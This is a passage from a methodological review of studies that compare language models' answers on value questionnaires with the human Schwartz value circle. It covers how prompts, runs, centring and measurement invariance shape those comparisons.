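If the prompts strongly determine the answers, as prompts that name a value are meant to, the 300 runs give little more information than 19 observations. Rozen and colleagues' study resembles this case, since it used 300 runs per prompt type and built its value prompts from 19 values, though using a male version of the questionnaire in half the runs and a female version in the other half adds some variety. The last row applies if all the runs of a prompt are identical, which a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee. At that setting, some models in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* gave the same ranking every time, but pairs of DeepSeek-V3 runs had an average correlation of only .60.

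The bootstrap should therefore resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt's runs together. In the two-factor version, prompts can take the place of people. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) likewise advises planning sample sizes around independent units, such as distinct prompts. It also warns that model answers vary so little that standard formulas can make a very small sample look sufficient.

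*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that when each prompt is run only once, a difference between two answers may be due to chance, even if it looks like an effect of the prompt. A few runs per prompt are enough to estimate this random variation, and after that new prompts are more useful than new runs.

Scores also depend on the mix of prompts. *Teaching Values to Machines* simulated populations by telling a model in each prompt which value to hold. The simulated correlations matched human ones better when the mix of values in the prompts followed human data. A bootstrap can't reveal this dependence because it only resamples the prompts the researcher chose.

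### How far prompts move the answers

Prompt wording can be treated as a source of sampling error, since a researcher who picks one wording has sampled it from many that mean the same thing. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) asked simulated shoppers whether they would buy sneakers, using 50 paraphrases of the same product message. They split the paraphrases into two halves and tested whether the shoppers preferred one half. Both halves described the same product, yet standard tests, which ignore this sampling error, found a significant preference more than 80% of the time in some setups.

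The tests failed because they assumed that the shoppers answered independently, when a given paraphrase tended to push many shoppers in the same direction. Helm and Priebe's alternative first averages the difference between the two messages over all shoppers for each paraphrase. It then swaps the message labels at random, one paraphrase at a time, to see what differences chance would produce. This kept the false positive rate close to the intended level.

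They also found that 20 paraphrases with five runs each detected real preferences much more often than five paraphrases with 20 runs each. This is partly because five paraphrases allow only 32 ways of swapping the labels. The smallest possible exact two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32, or about .06, so the test can never reach significance at the 5% level.

Changes in presentation have similar effects on questions about values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the full text of an answer. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was .114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also asked models to judge cover letters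 written to reflect different cultural values in a hiring task. The number of points on the rating scale significantly affected the results for five of six cultural dimensions, and asking the model to explain its reasoning first affected three.

In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gives its most common answer across different versions of a question. They set the temperature to zero so that changes in the answers would come from the prompt.

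| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Value and opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | .938 | .933 |
| Paraphrase | .938 | .888 |
| Answer labels | .827 | .771 |
| Layout | .873 | .743 |
| Order of options | .485 | .328 |
| All changes | .849 | .787 |

The result for the order of options seems too low to take at face value, since .25 is the minimum for a question with four options. Kamal and colleagues tracked the correct answer through each reordering, but opinion questions have no correct answer. If they compared the letters chosen instead of the options those letters stood for, a model that always chose the same option would have looked inconsistent. The figures for paraphrases and layout don't have this problem.

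Most of this evidence is about single answers or averages, so it is more relevant to the value profile than to the value structure. The structure changes only if the wording affects some characters more than others, or if different characters get different wordings.

The second case can arise when researchers take the sensible precaution of reversing the answer options in half the samples to balance out the effect of their order. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which did this, reversing the options moved a small model's average answers by about .20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to one full point on a six-point scale. If half the characters score a point higher on everything, unrelated values will correlate, just as they do when a researcher pools two groups with different averages. Centring each character's ratings removes this correlation, as long as the shift is the same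 for every value.

There is little direct evidence on how wording affects whole structures. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* had GPT-5.1 rank its 140 statements under a reworded prompt, but used only three runs per wording, too few to compute a structure. The average ranking correlated only .10 with the original at a temperature of zero, and .30 at 0.7. Random variation between runs explains only part of these low correlations. Single runs with the same prompt correlated at about .48, so two averages of three runs each should correlate at about .74. The study's structural scores look precise, with a standard deviation of only about .03 across different subsets of runs, but that figure doesn't include the effect of wording.

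Researchers also sample from possible languages, and usually choose English. Ye and colleagues list studies that tested whether models' values stay stable across languages, wordings, formats and option orders. Finding the same structure in English and Turkish would be much stronger evidence than finding it in two English paraphrases.

Scores also vary between versions of a model, so a result for one version is weak evidence about the next. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, the Procrustes correlation with the human map was .37 for DeepSeek-V3 and .14 for its successor, V3.1, at a temperature of zero. At 0.7, the correlations were .23 and .20, so most of the gap depended on the temperature. Helm and Priebe found that even the direction of a preference could differ between models in the same family.

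Averaging over many wordings reduces the error due to wording. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 paraphrases of each World Values Survey question, after finding that answers could change with the capitalisation of "God" or the spelling of "organisation". If wording effects are independent, averaging over 20 paraphrases reduces their standard deviation by a factor of about 4.5.

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) objects that using more prompts doesn't show whether a model understands the question and has an underlying belief about it. I think this is a good objection to calling the average across prompts the model's own value. It matters less for a claim about how the model behaves across a stated set of prompts, which is all that sampling can support.

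### When the answers barely vary

A correlation is undefined when every run gives the same answer, because the formula divides zero by zero. Rozen and colleagues found this with one model, and several models in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* returned identical rankings in every run, which left their structures undefined. An undefined result is different from a score of zero, which would mean that the structures could be compared and didn't match.

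Answers that barely vary are more dangerous than answers that don't vary at all, because software still produces a correlation. Suppose 299 of 300 runs rate both power and achievement at 2, and one rates both at 3. The correlation is exactly 1. If one run had instead raised only power and another only achievement, the correlation would have been −.003. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero in the first case, even though the correlation depends entirely on one run.

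Model answers often vary little. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) queried each of 106 models 150,000 times with survey questions. Answers changed between repeats, but the advanced models didn't show the diversity of human values. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) describes a "correct-answer effect", in which most of a model's answers fall into the same category. This effect can hide differences between experimental conditions and bias statistical tests.

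The answer format can also erase differences between scores. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. With a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries had the same score.

Raising a model's temperature makes its answers vary, but it doesn't add people with different values. If the randomness affects each value separately, it pulls the correlations between values towards zero. It can also create correlations when the model answers the whole questionnaire in one conversation, because a random high rating for power may influence its later rating for achievement. Those correlations would show how consistent the model is within a conversation, whereas human correlations come from lasting differences between people.

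## Which comparisons between model and human values are meaningful?

A comparison between a model's value structure and people's is meaningful only if both sets of correlations describe the same kind of variation. Human value correlations usually describe differences between people. For example, power and achievement correlate positively because people who care more about one tend to care more about the other. A single language model isn't a population, so researchers have to choose something else to vary, and that choice determines what a match would mean. Even a well-chosen comparison can mislead, because a model can arrange values in the human order just by knowing what the words mean.

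### What takes the place of a person?

Having one model play many characters produces the data most like those from a human survey. Every character fills in the whole questionnaire, and the researcher can copy the mix of ages, countries and priorities in a real population. But the correlations in these data describe how the model expects people to differ. Even if those expectations are accurate, they may provide no evidence of how the model weighs values when it isn't playing a character.

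*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested whether 37 models, acting as survey respondents for workplace questionnaires, kept related subscales apart in their answers. It used the heterotrait–monotrait ratio, which divides the average correlation between items from two different subscales by the typical correlation between items from the same subscale. A ratio above .85 suggests that the two subscales don't measure different things. The ratio exceeded .85 for 4 of 12 pairs of subscales in people's answers, and for two thirds of the pairs on average in the models' answers. A model that did the same with values might barely distinguish benevolence from universalism. Representational similarity analysis could easily miss this, because the two values are close together in people too.

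The same study found that some fairly high scores could have arisen by chance. On a 17-item questionnaire about engagement at work, the models' factors had an average congruence of .859 with the human factors, but random matches averaged .764. Ten of the 37 models, including one that scored .856, were within the range expected by chance.

Treating each model as one respondent avoids the need to invent characters, and the differences between models are lasting, as they are between people. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, values, well-being and other topics, and found one dominant dimension of variation between models. A value circle needs two dimensions, so if one dimension also dominated the value items, their map would be close to a line. Fifty respondents is also a small sample. Even if the models were independent,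 the standard error of a correlation near zero would be about .14, and models that share training data are not independent.

Repeated runs of one prompt are the weakest substitute for people. They resemble one person filling in the same questionnaire repeatedly, so they are useful for measuring how stable the answers are.

A researcher can derive a value structure for a single model by recording which values it serves in many different situations. In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018) did something similar with people, asking 374 participants about the values behind 13,873 everyday acts, about 37 each. The value circle appeared for acts that people had chosen freely, but not for the others. A scenario whose instructions dictate the answer would resemble an unchosen act, so a model needs scenarios that leave the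 decision open.

The scenarios themselves can create a structure. If every scenario offers a choice between achievement and benevolence, the two values will have a correlation of −1 whatever the model chooses.

Researchers can also measure distances between value statements inside the network, without using respondents, as *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) does with internal directions for the ten values. These distances are exact and repeatable, but a network has to represent what a statement means whether or not the model would act on it. The distances are therefore best compared with people's judgements of how similar two values are, rather than with correlations between people's ratings of how important each value is.

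### Structures at different levels

The relation between two values can differ depending on whether a researcher compares people or follows one person over time. In this invented example, two people rate how much achievement and benevolence mattered to them on each of two days.

| | Achievement | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, Monday | 1 | 3 |
| Anna, Tuesday | 3 | 1 |
| Ben, Monday | 3 | 5 |
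| Ben, Tuesday | 5 | 3 |

Ben's averages for achievement and benevolence are both higher than Anna's, so the two values are positively correlated across people. But each person cares less about benevolence on days when they care more about achievement, so the correlation within each person is −1. Correlating all four rows gives zero, which matches neither the correlation across people nor the one within each person.

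If a data set has 50 runs from each of 20 models, correlations across all 1,000 runs mix differences between models with variation within each model. Researchers should therefore analyse the two separately.

In people, value structures at different levels are similar but not identical. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, distinguish value traits (a person's general preferences) from value states (how much each value matters in a particular act). Each can have a structure between people and a structure within a person. They measured all four structures in partly overlapping samples of 449, 293 and 218 adults. Participants filled in the PVQ-RR three times, five to seven weeks apart, and reported on their everyday actions for a week.

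All four structures were stable over time and partly agreed with Schwartz's circle. The researchers argue that the within-person structure of value states comes closest to what the theory describes, because the conflicts in it happen within a person. If they are right, a model's choices across situations would test the theory better than its answers for 1,000 characters, even though those answers look more like the usual human data.

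A questionnaire may also be a poor guide to which values people or models prioritize when they act. In the 2018 study of everyday acts, the ranking of values in those acts differed substantially from the ranking in people's general preferences. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a gap between what language models say about themselves and how they behave.

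Researchers can also score how well one respondent's profile fits the circle. Daniel, Döring and Cieciuch did this for children in *Development of intraindividual value structures in middle childhood*, using unfolding analysis, which places people and values on the same map, with each person nearest the values they rate highest. A researcher could score a single model this way without inventing any characters. A good score would mean that the model's ratings rise and fall smoothly around the circle, as many people's do, but the model could still have quite different priorities from any particular person.

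Researchers can also study value structure at the country level by averaging the answers in each country and correlating the averages. This shows whether countries that value power more also value achievement more. In *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?*, Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues (2010) compared country-level structures with individual-level ones, using data from 53 and 66 countries. They mapped the structures by multidimensional scaling and aligned the maps with generalised Procrustes analysis, which fits several maps to a common one. The structures were substantially similar but not quite the same. The small number of countries and shifts in the positions of individual items explained part of the difference.

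When a study uses models as respondents, it isn't obvious whether a model is more like a person or a country. A model gives one set of answers, as a person does, but it learned from text by millions of people. The value structures found across people and across countries are so similar that a sample of 50 models is probably too small to show which one the models match better.

### Motives or meanings?

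A value circle can arise because motives conflict or because some words are closer in meaning than others. Borg, Dobewall and Aavik (2016), in *Personal values and their structure under universal and lexical approaches*, describe the motivational explanation, in which people look for a compromise among partly incompatible values, so someone who moves towards power has to move away from universalism. Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007), in *Basic human values*, offer a semantic explanation. They point out that people could consult their motives for the first few items of a questionnaire and then rate the rest by their meaning, giving near-synonyms similar ratings and opposites different ones.

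The semantic explanation is the obvious one to rule out for a language model. Text contains a lot of information about which words have similar meanings, and a model that has learned it could reproduce the circle without holding any of the values.

People's judgements of what values mean are enough to produce something close to Schwartz's circle. *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with 1,086 participants in Britain and Brazil, which asked how similar values were rather than how important they were. In one study, participants read a short definition of each of the ten basic values and rated the similarity of every pair from 0 to 100. The resulting maps had Procrustes correlations of .89 in Britain and .92 in Brazil with positions based on Schwartz's theory.

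The test behind those scores was less strict than it sounds, because the researchers checked the fit to the four higher-order groups, not to the exact order of the ten values. The definitions also described each value's goal, so the judgements may have reflected more than word meaning. When people sorted all 57 values of the Schwartz Value Survey into piles, the correlation fell to .49, and the map mostly separated personal values from social values.

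The final study is the most useful for models because the same 152 people did both tasks. They arranged the 57 values on a screen by similarity and also rated how important each value was to them. The map of meanings and the map of importance correlated at .74. Subtracting the square of this from 1 gives a disparity of 0.45, so the two maps clearly differ. But they are much more alike than unrelated maps usually are. By the approximation used earlier for random maps, only 5% of unrelated pairs with 57 points would have a correlation above .26.

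A model that exactly reproduced these people's judgments of what the words meant, but had no information about what they cared about, would therefore score .74 against their importance ratings and easily pass a permutation test. Comparisons of models and people should report this semantic baseline alongside the chance level and the noise ceiling, because a score above chance could still be below the baseline.

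Pakizeh and colleagues tried to separate meaning from motive in people by measuring response times. Students rated the importance of two values in quick succession. They rated the second value faster when it was compatible or in conflict with the first than when the two were unrelated. Schwartz's circular model of values predicts this pattern if people store each value in memory together with its compatible and conflicting values.

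In a later experiment, 48 students also rated how closely the values in each pair were related in meaning. Related meanings sped up responses, but distance on the circle still affected response speed after the researchers controlled for meaning.

This is evidence that the human circle isn't only about words, but it isn't conclusive. The students rated meaning on a four-point scale, which may be too rough to fully control for the influence of meaning. Opposites are a particular problem because they can be strongly associated in memory even if people wouldn't call them related in meaning, so the semantic explanation could also predict fast responses to conflicting values.

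### Which values models confuse

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested whether language models can recognise values in text, without asking what the models themselves prefer. They gave 21 model runs 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of ten basic values, and asked for the three values each text most clearly expressed. The models saw the names of the values but no definitions. One run produced too many unusable answers, so the main analysis covers the other 20.

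The models' first choice was right for 68.3% of the texts, and the right value was among their three choices for 89.2%. Of their 6,153 errors, 50.9% were on a neighbouring value on the circle, compared with 24.4% expected by chance, and 6.4% were on the opposite value, compared with 10.8% expected by chance. To calculate the chance figures, the researchers shuffled the wrong answers within each model while keeping the total for each label the same, which accounts for any tendency to overuse certain labels.

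Knowledge of meaning is therefore enough to produce a rough circle in language models. When the models made errors, they stayed within the right higher-order group more often than chance. The paper reports that 55.5% of errors crossed a boundary between groups, compared with about 82% if errors were spread evenly over the other nine values (this report's own calculation).

The labels treated as correct are somewhat uncertain. Two other language models labelled a large pool of texts, and the researchers selected the clearest texts from those on which the two models agreed. Two people later labelled each selected text independently. At least one of them agreed with the original label on 95% of the texts, but they agreed with each other on only 62.4%. Many of the tested models' errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous texts. All the main patterns remained when the researchers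 used only the 611 texts on which both people agreed with the original label.

Some confusions went mostly in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9% of benevolence texts as universalism. In many of the mislabelled universalism texts, the models treated concern for everyone as care for particular people. The confusion between stimulation and hedonism was more even, at 18.2% in one direction and 14.5% in the other.

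A dissimilarity matrix can't show this difference, because it has only one distance for each pair. Averaging the two directions gives about 16% for both pairs, so universalism would appear as close to benevolence as stimulation is to hedonism.

The models also had very different weaknesses. One labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. Models from the same family were no more alike in their errors than models from different families. A semantic baseline should therefore come from the model under study as well as from people.

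These confusions can also make a value structure appear where there is none. Some researchers measure values by having a language model label what respondents write, and *From Prompts to Constructs* cites one such method whose results largely reproduced the circle. Suppose respondents vary equally in how much they write about universalism and benevolence, and the two amounts are unrelated. By this report's own calculation, a model that mislabelled 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence, and made no other errors, would produce a correlation of about .28 between the measured amounts. Since most confusions are between neighbouring values, labelling errors could make almost any collection of texts appear to fit the circle better.

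Controlling for semantic distances may not separate meaning from motive, for the same reasons that the partial Mantel test can fail. A better approach is to look for cases where meaning and motive predict different arrangements of values.

In Coelho and colleagues' arrangement task, conservation values partly merged with self-transcendence values. If people's importance ratings keep two of those values apart, a model that relied on meaning would wrongly group them. A model that kept them apart would have learned something beyond meaning, but that might be a fact about people rather than a priority of its own.

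### Is the right structure enough for simulation?

The source of the structure may not matter to someone who wants to simulate people. *Teaching Values to Machines* takes this practical approach, presenting models told to hold particular values as a way to simulate human experiments. A researcher who wants to try out a questionnaire before paying for 1,000 respondents needs realistic answers. If the model's semantic knowledge produces them, it doesn't matter whether the model cares about tradition.

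This is a strong argument, but a simulation has to meet requirements that a structural match doesn't test. If every correlation is twice as large among simulated people as among real people, representational similarity analysis with Pearson correlations gives a perfect score. But the number of respondents needed to detect a correlation is roughly proportional to 1/*r*², so a researcher who planned a study from the simulation would recruit about a quarter of the people needed. The blurred subscales in *Plausible but Not Valid* suggest that this kind of exaggeration is a real risk.

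A useful simulation also has to predict how values relate to other things, such as behaviour, for groups whose data didn't shape the prompts. *Teaching Values to Machines* examines links among values and between values and behaviour. Success in such tests would justify using the model as a stand-in for people in similar studies, but not claims about what the model values when it acts for a user.

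### Do the questions measure the same thing?

A fair comparison starts with the same instrument, including the same items, answer options and scoring. *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, for example, gave people and models the same ranking task. But identical questions can still measure different things in different groups. Psychologists call the requirement that they don't measurement invariance, and they usually test it with a model of each answer:

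*x* = τ + λξ + ε.

Here *x* is the answer to an item, ξ is the respondent's true standing on the value, λ is how strongly the item reflects that value, τ is the answer expected when ξ is zero, and ε is noise.

| Level of invariance | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which values | Whether the same values exist in both groups |
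| Metric | λ for every item as well | How values relate to one another |
| Scalar | τ for every item as well | How important each value is on average |

Comparing value structures requires metric invariance, while comparing value profiles also requires scalar invariance. Suppose a model's characters rate wealth highly when they are meant to be admirable, and people rate it highly when they want power. The wealth item then reflects different things in the two groups, and its correlations with other items aren't comparable even if they are equal.

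Evidence from personality questionnaires is discouraging. As *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* recounts, Dorner and colleagues gave a standard personality inventory to three language models in 2023. The models tended to agree with items whatever their content, even when pairs of items described opposite traits, and this bias reached 1.5 points on the scale. The items didn't group into the five expected factors, and the human factor model fitted the answers badly. Cronbach's alpha was sometimes acceptable anyway, so consistent answers to related items don't prove that a questionnaire works for a model. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes similar failures for traditional value questionnaires, whose correlations violated basic theoretical expectations.

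A tendency to agree, like other differences in how respondents use a scale, affects the structure only if it varies between characters. The personality inventory can reveal this tendency because it includes reversed items. The PVQ has none, so a respondent who agrees with everything looks the same as one who cares about everything.

The way researchers administer a questionnaire can also affect models and people differently. Salecha and colleagues found in 2024 that as models answered more items, their answers moved towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations. If a model answers 57 items in one conversation, its later answers may be more biased than earlier ones. Xie and colleagues found in 2025 that models refused to answer standard human scales about 30% of the time, and that translating an item changed scores by 5% to 20%. If a model mostly refuses items about power,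 the remaining answers aren't a fair sample of its responses.

### What centring removes

Centring each respondent's ratings changes what the correlations mean, as well as pulling their average below zero (to about −0.11 for ten values). If *k* values have equal variances and each has the same average correlation with the others, centring turns a raw correlation *r* into

(*r* − *m*)/(1 − *m*), where *m* = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r̄*)/*k*

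and *r̄* is the average raw correlation. (The formula is this report's own.)

*Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) reports raw correlations for 54,673 people in the European Social Survey. The correlations average .27 and range from −.04 to .57, and 98% are positive. These figures give an *m* of .34, so two values that are uncorrelated in the raw ratings would have a correlation of about −.52 after centring. A negative correlation between centred values means that people who care more about one care *relatively* less about the other, though not necessarily less in absolute terms.

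Under these assumptions, centring changes every correlation by the same linear formula, so Pearson and rank comparisons between two structures stay the same. In real data, some values correlate more strongly with the rest than others do, so centring can also change the rank order of the correlations. Researchers should centre both groups or neither, because the sign and size of correlations can't be compared between a raw human matrix and a centred model matrix.

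Centring can also make a structure look rounder. Borg and Bardi mapped six samples twice, once letting the values fall anywhere and once forcing them onto a perfect circle. Centring reduced the misfit of the forced circle in all six samples. Among 327 British students, for example, it fell from .195 to .155. But centring also increased the misfit of the free map in all six, sometimes only slightly. A rounder map after centring is therefore weak evidence that a model has a human value structure, unless the values are also in the right order.

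Centring may remove different things from people and models. Borg and Bardi argue that a person's average rating is more than a response habit. In the European data, this average correlated .22 with having a sense of direction in life, perhaps because people who rate many values highly rely on values more in general. A model's average rating could reflect only a tendency to agree.

Centring may also remove different amounts of variance from human and model ratings. By the formula above, it leaves about 66% of the variance in the European ratings. If a model's characters varied so much in their tendency to agree that the raw correlations averaged .90, centring would leave only 9%, and much of that could be noise. Reporting results with and without centring, along with the variance that remains, would show whether a match depends on this step.

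### Matching claims to comparisons

The table pairs each claim about a model with the human data that could support it. Every comparison also needs a chance level, a noise ceiling, and the same items and scoring for people and models.

| Claim | Data from models | Data from people | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model can simulate a population's value structure | Answers from many characters | Correlations between people in that population | Correlations of the right size, and correct predictions for groups that didn't shape the prompts |
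| Language models differ from one another as people do | One set of answers from each of many models | Correlations between people | Many more than 50 models, with an allowance for shared training |
| Language models differ from one another as countries do | One set of answers from each of many models | Correlations between country averages | A better match than with the individual-level structure |
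| One model trades values off as people do | Choices across many open situations | Within-person correlations across freely chosen acts | Situations that don't build in the trade-off |
| A model knows how values are related in meaning | Similarity judgements, labelling errors or internal distances | Similarity judgements | Different wordings of the same values |
| A model's answers are stable | Repeated runs and reworded prompts | The same people answering twice | Enough variation between runs to calculate a score |
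| Conflicts between motives, and not only word meanings, shape a model's choices | Choices in situations where motive and meaning predict different results | People's choices in the same situations | A match that exceeds the semantic baseline |

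## Do models told to hold a value reproduce the human value circle?

Language models told to hold a value reproduce the human value circle, and the match is far too close to be chance. However, their simulated respondents differ because the prompts name the values each should hold. The circle therefore shows that a model can predict what else someone who prizes a value such as power would endorse. It is weak evidence about what the model itself would choose.

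Two studies provide most of the evidence. Rozen and colleagues compared value prompting with four other kinds of prompt. *Teaching Values to Machines*, by Asaf Yehudai, Naama Rozen and Ariel Gera, mixed value-prompted runs into simulated populations and examined behaviour.

### Five kinds of prompt

Rozen and colleagues gave the 57-item PVQ-RR to six models, all since superseded. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, 300 times per prompt at a temperature of 0 and 300 times at 0.7. The basic prompt contained only the instructions. The other four also told the model who it was:

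- a person with a named value, described by a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws"
- a person with a random age, gender, occupation and hobby
- a character that the model had invented in two or three sentences
- a person with a title and surname, such as Ms. Rios

The researchers correlated the 19 values across the 300 runs, turned the correlations into a two-dimensional map, and used Procrustes rotation to fit it to a map made from Schwartz and Cieciuch's data on 53,472 people. The table gives the misfit at a temperature of 0, then at 0.7.

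| Model | Basic | Named value | Demographics | Invented character | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92, 0.88 | 0.23, 0.22 | 0.53, 0.74 | 0.25, 0.22 | 0.32, 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87, 0.69 | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.42, 0.75 | 0.39, 0.28 | 0.71, 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80, 0.57 | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.47, 0.47 | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.60, 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61, 0.44 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.29, 0.22 | 0.37, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.44 |
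| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42, 0.82 | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.19, 0.16 | 0.39, 0.32 | 0.23, 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none, 0.64 | 0.16, 0.17 | none, 0.15 | 0.31, 0.25 | 0.23, 0.19 |

These figures are almost certainly disparities on the usual scale from 0 to 1, although the paper calls them sums of squared differences. If a program scales the human map so that its squared coordinates add up to 1, the sum of squared gaps after fitting equals 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the two maps. Disparities of 0.23 and 0.10 therefore correspond to correlations of .88 and .95, which agree within rounding with the .87 to .95 that the paper reports for value prompting.

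### Against chance and against people

Two random maps of 19 values have an average disparity of about 0.92, and about 5% of such pairs fall below 0.80. Four of the 11 basic-prompt results, from 0.82 to 0.92, are therefore indistinguishable from random maps, and a fifth result is borderline. With value prompting, the worst result is 0.23, and fewer than one in ten billion pairs of random maps would have a disparity that low. The results for the demographic, character and name prompts also all fall below the 5% threshold, some only narrowly.

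The basic prompt did badly because it produced hardly any meaningful variation. In an earlier version of the paper, Rozen and colleagues report that at a temperature of 0, Gemini gave the same answer in every run to 50 of the 57 items, so the scores for at least 12 of the 19 values never changed. GPT-4's answers did vary, but items measuring the same value hardly varied together (Cronbach's alpha was .14). At a temperature of 0.7, alpha was about zero for both models, so the higher temperature added only noise.

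The models' value profiles resembled people's much more closely than their value structures did. For many models and prompts, the ranking of the 19 values correlated above .80 (Spearman) with the human ranking. GPT-4 with the basic prompt was the clear exception. It ranked obeying rules first, which people rank 16th, and caring for close others 18th, which people rank first. Most of the other models had a roughly human ranking by default, even when their maps were close to random.

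With value prompting, the models' rankings correlated .75 to .85 with the human ranking. For comparison, the paper reports a correlation of .79 between two human rankings, one from Schwartz and Cieciuch's data and one from representative samples in the European Social Survey, though apparently over ten values instead of 19. It doesn't present this figure as a ceiling for the models. At a temperature of 0, all six models ranked protecting nature higher than people do, and five ranked hedonism lower.

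For the structure, the paper reports no human-to-human comparison or permutation test, and it doesn't specify which test produced its "p < .001". The data from the 49 cultural groups suggest that a typical group has a disparity of about 0.10 from the average of all the groups. Value-prompted Gemini, Llama 70B and Gemma 9B therefore came about as close to the overall human map as a typical cultural group does, while GPT-4 had about twice the disparity. This comparison is approximate because the paper doesn't specify whether it weighted the 49 groups equally.

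### What the prompt supplies and what the model adds

Value prompting creates a population in which respondents differ mainly in the value they were told to hold. Suppose the values are evenly spaced around a circle, with value *i* at the angle θ*ᵢ*, and a prompt names the value at the angle φ. If the model's score for value *i* is

*a* + *b* cos(θ*ᵢ* − φ),

and each value gets the same number of runs, then the correlation between values *i* and *j* is exactly cos(θ*ᵢ* − θ*ⱼ*). The resulting map is a perfect circle. (This calculation and the next are this report's own.)

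Rozen and colleagues found roughly this response. For each named value, they ordered the model's 19 scores around the theoretical circle, starting from the named value, and then averaged the 19 curves. Scores were highest for the named value and fell with distance from it, following a sine wave in every model except Gemma 2 9B. The researchers present the curve as an explanation of why value prompting works. It is a good explanation but not separate evidence, because the curve and the circular map are two descriptions of the same answers. Any response that falls steadily with distance produces a circle, even if it doesn't follow a sine wave, which may be why Gemma 2 9B still had one of the best maps.

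If a model raised its score only for the named value and left the other 18 alone, every pair of values would have the same correlation, −1/18, and no order around the circle would fit better than any other. To produce the circle, a model must also adjust the other scores to reflect which values tend to go together in people, such as scoring power higher when the prompt names ambition. The researchers find the result informative mainly because each prompt names only one value, yet the other scores follow the human pattern. They conclude that models have a "deeper, implicit understanding of human value structures".

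The evidence supports that conclusion if "understanding" means knowing which values people tend to hold together. The paper's earlier version concludes that language models don't have a consistent, human-like value system of their own that researchers could study.

The required knowledge may also be fairly shallow. The phrases in the prompts come from another questionnaire about the same 19 values, so a model can reproduce much of the circle by picking out the items that resemble the phrase it was given. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that numerical representations of the PVQ-RR items' text recover the value dimensions about as well as human data do, so the wording alone contains much of the structure.

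*Teaching Values to Machines* gives its models even more help by defining the values in its prompts. The power prompt, for example, defines power as "social status and prestige, and control or dominance over people and resources". In one test, the models answered yes-or-no questions about personality, politics and ethics under each value prompt. With the full definitions, conservation and openness to change produced opposing patterns of answers, as did self-enhancement and self-transcendence. These oppositions were less consistent when the prompt only named the value. Part of the structure therefore seems to depend on the definitions, although a bare word such as "power" is also more ambiguous.

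The results for prompts that name no value are more convincing, because the researchers didn't choose the respondents' priorities. Given only a title and surname, Gemma 2 9B had a disparity of 0.12 at a temperature of 0.7, almost as low as with value prompting. Randomness alone can't explain the low disparity, since the basic prompt scored 0.82 at the same temperature. With demographic prompts, Gemma 2 27B scored 0.15, slightly better than its 0.17 with value prompting. These models apparently associated names, ages and occupations with combinations of values like those found in people. But the result varies greatly between models, and Gemini's disparity with names was as high as 0.71.

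### Many runs, few prompts

The large number of runs hides how few different prompts there were. The paper's appendix lists 20 phrases for value prompting, one for each of the 19 values and one for animal welfare. If Rozen and colleagues used all 20 equally, each accounted for 15 of the 300 runs. With the questionnaire's male and female versions, that makes at most 40 distinct prompts. (The appendix also attaches the phrases for the two power values to the wrong labels, but these values are neighbours, so a mix-up would barely change the response curve.)

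*Teaching Values to Machines* asked more than five million questions, but its value maps are based on ten value prompts, each repeated 100 times, plus an unprompted model in one case. Repeated runs of the same prompt aren't separate respondents, so these populations contain about ten different respondents.

Ten prompts is a reasonable number if the claim is only about those ten values, because the prompts cover all of them. But each value has only one description, which is a weakness because, according to the paper, the wording of the prompts could substantially affect the results.

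### Mixing value-prompted runs into a population

The mix of named values also affects the structure. A population with equally many people devoted to each value is unlike any real one, and by the calculation above it favours an evenly round circle, whereas the human circle is nearly flat in some countries. *Teaching Values to Machines* therefore tried five ways of mixing the runs, using the 40-item PVQ and seven models, from Flan-T5-XXL to Qwen3-235B. Three of the mixes use an earlier estimate of how many people have each value as their dominant one. By that estimate, up to 53% of people have no dominant value.

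| Mix of runs | Average similarity to the human map |
|---|---|
| Each of the ten values equally often | .79 |
| Human proportions, leaving out people with no dominant value | .81 |
| Human proportions, dividing people with no dominant value equally among the ten | .82 |
| Human proportions, using the unprompted model for people with no dominant value | .83 |
| More weight to prompts under which the model's value correlations looked more human | .79 |

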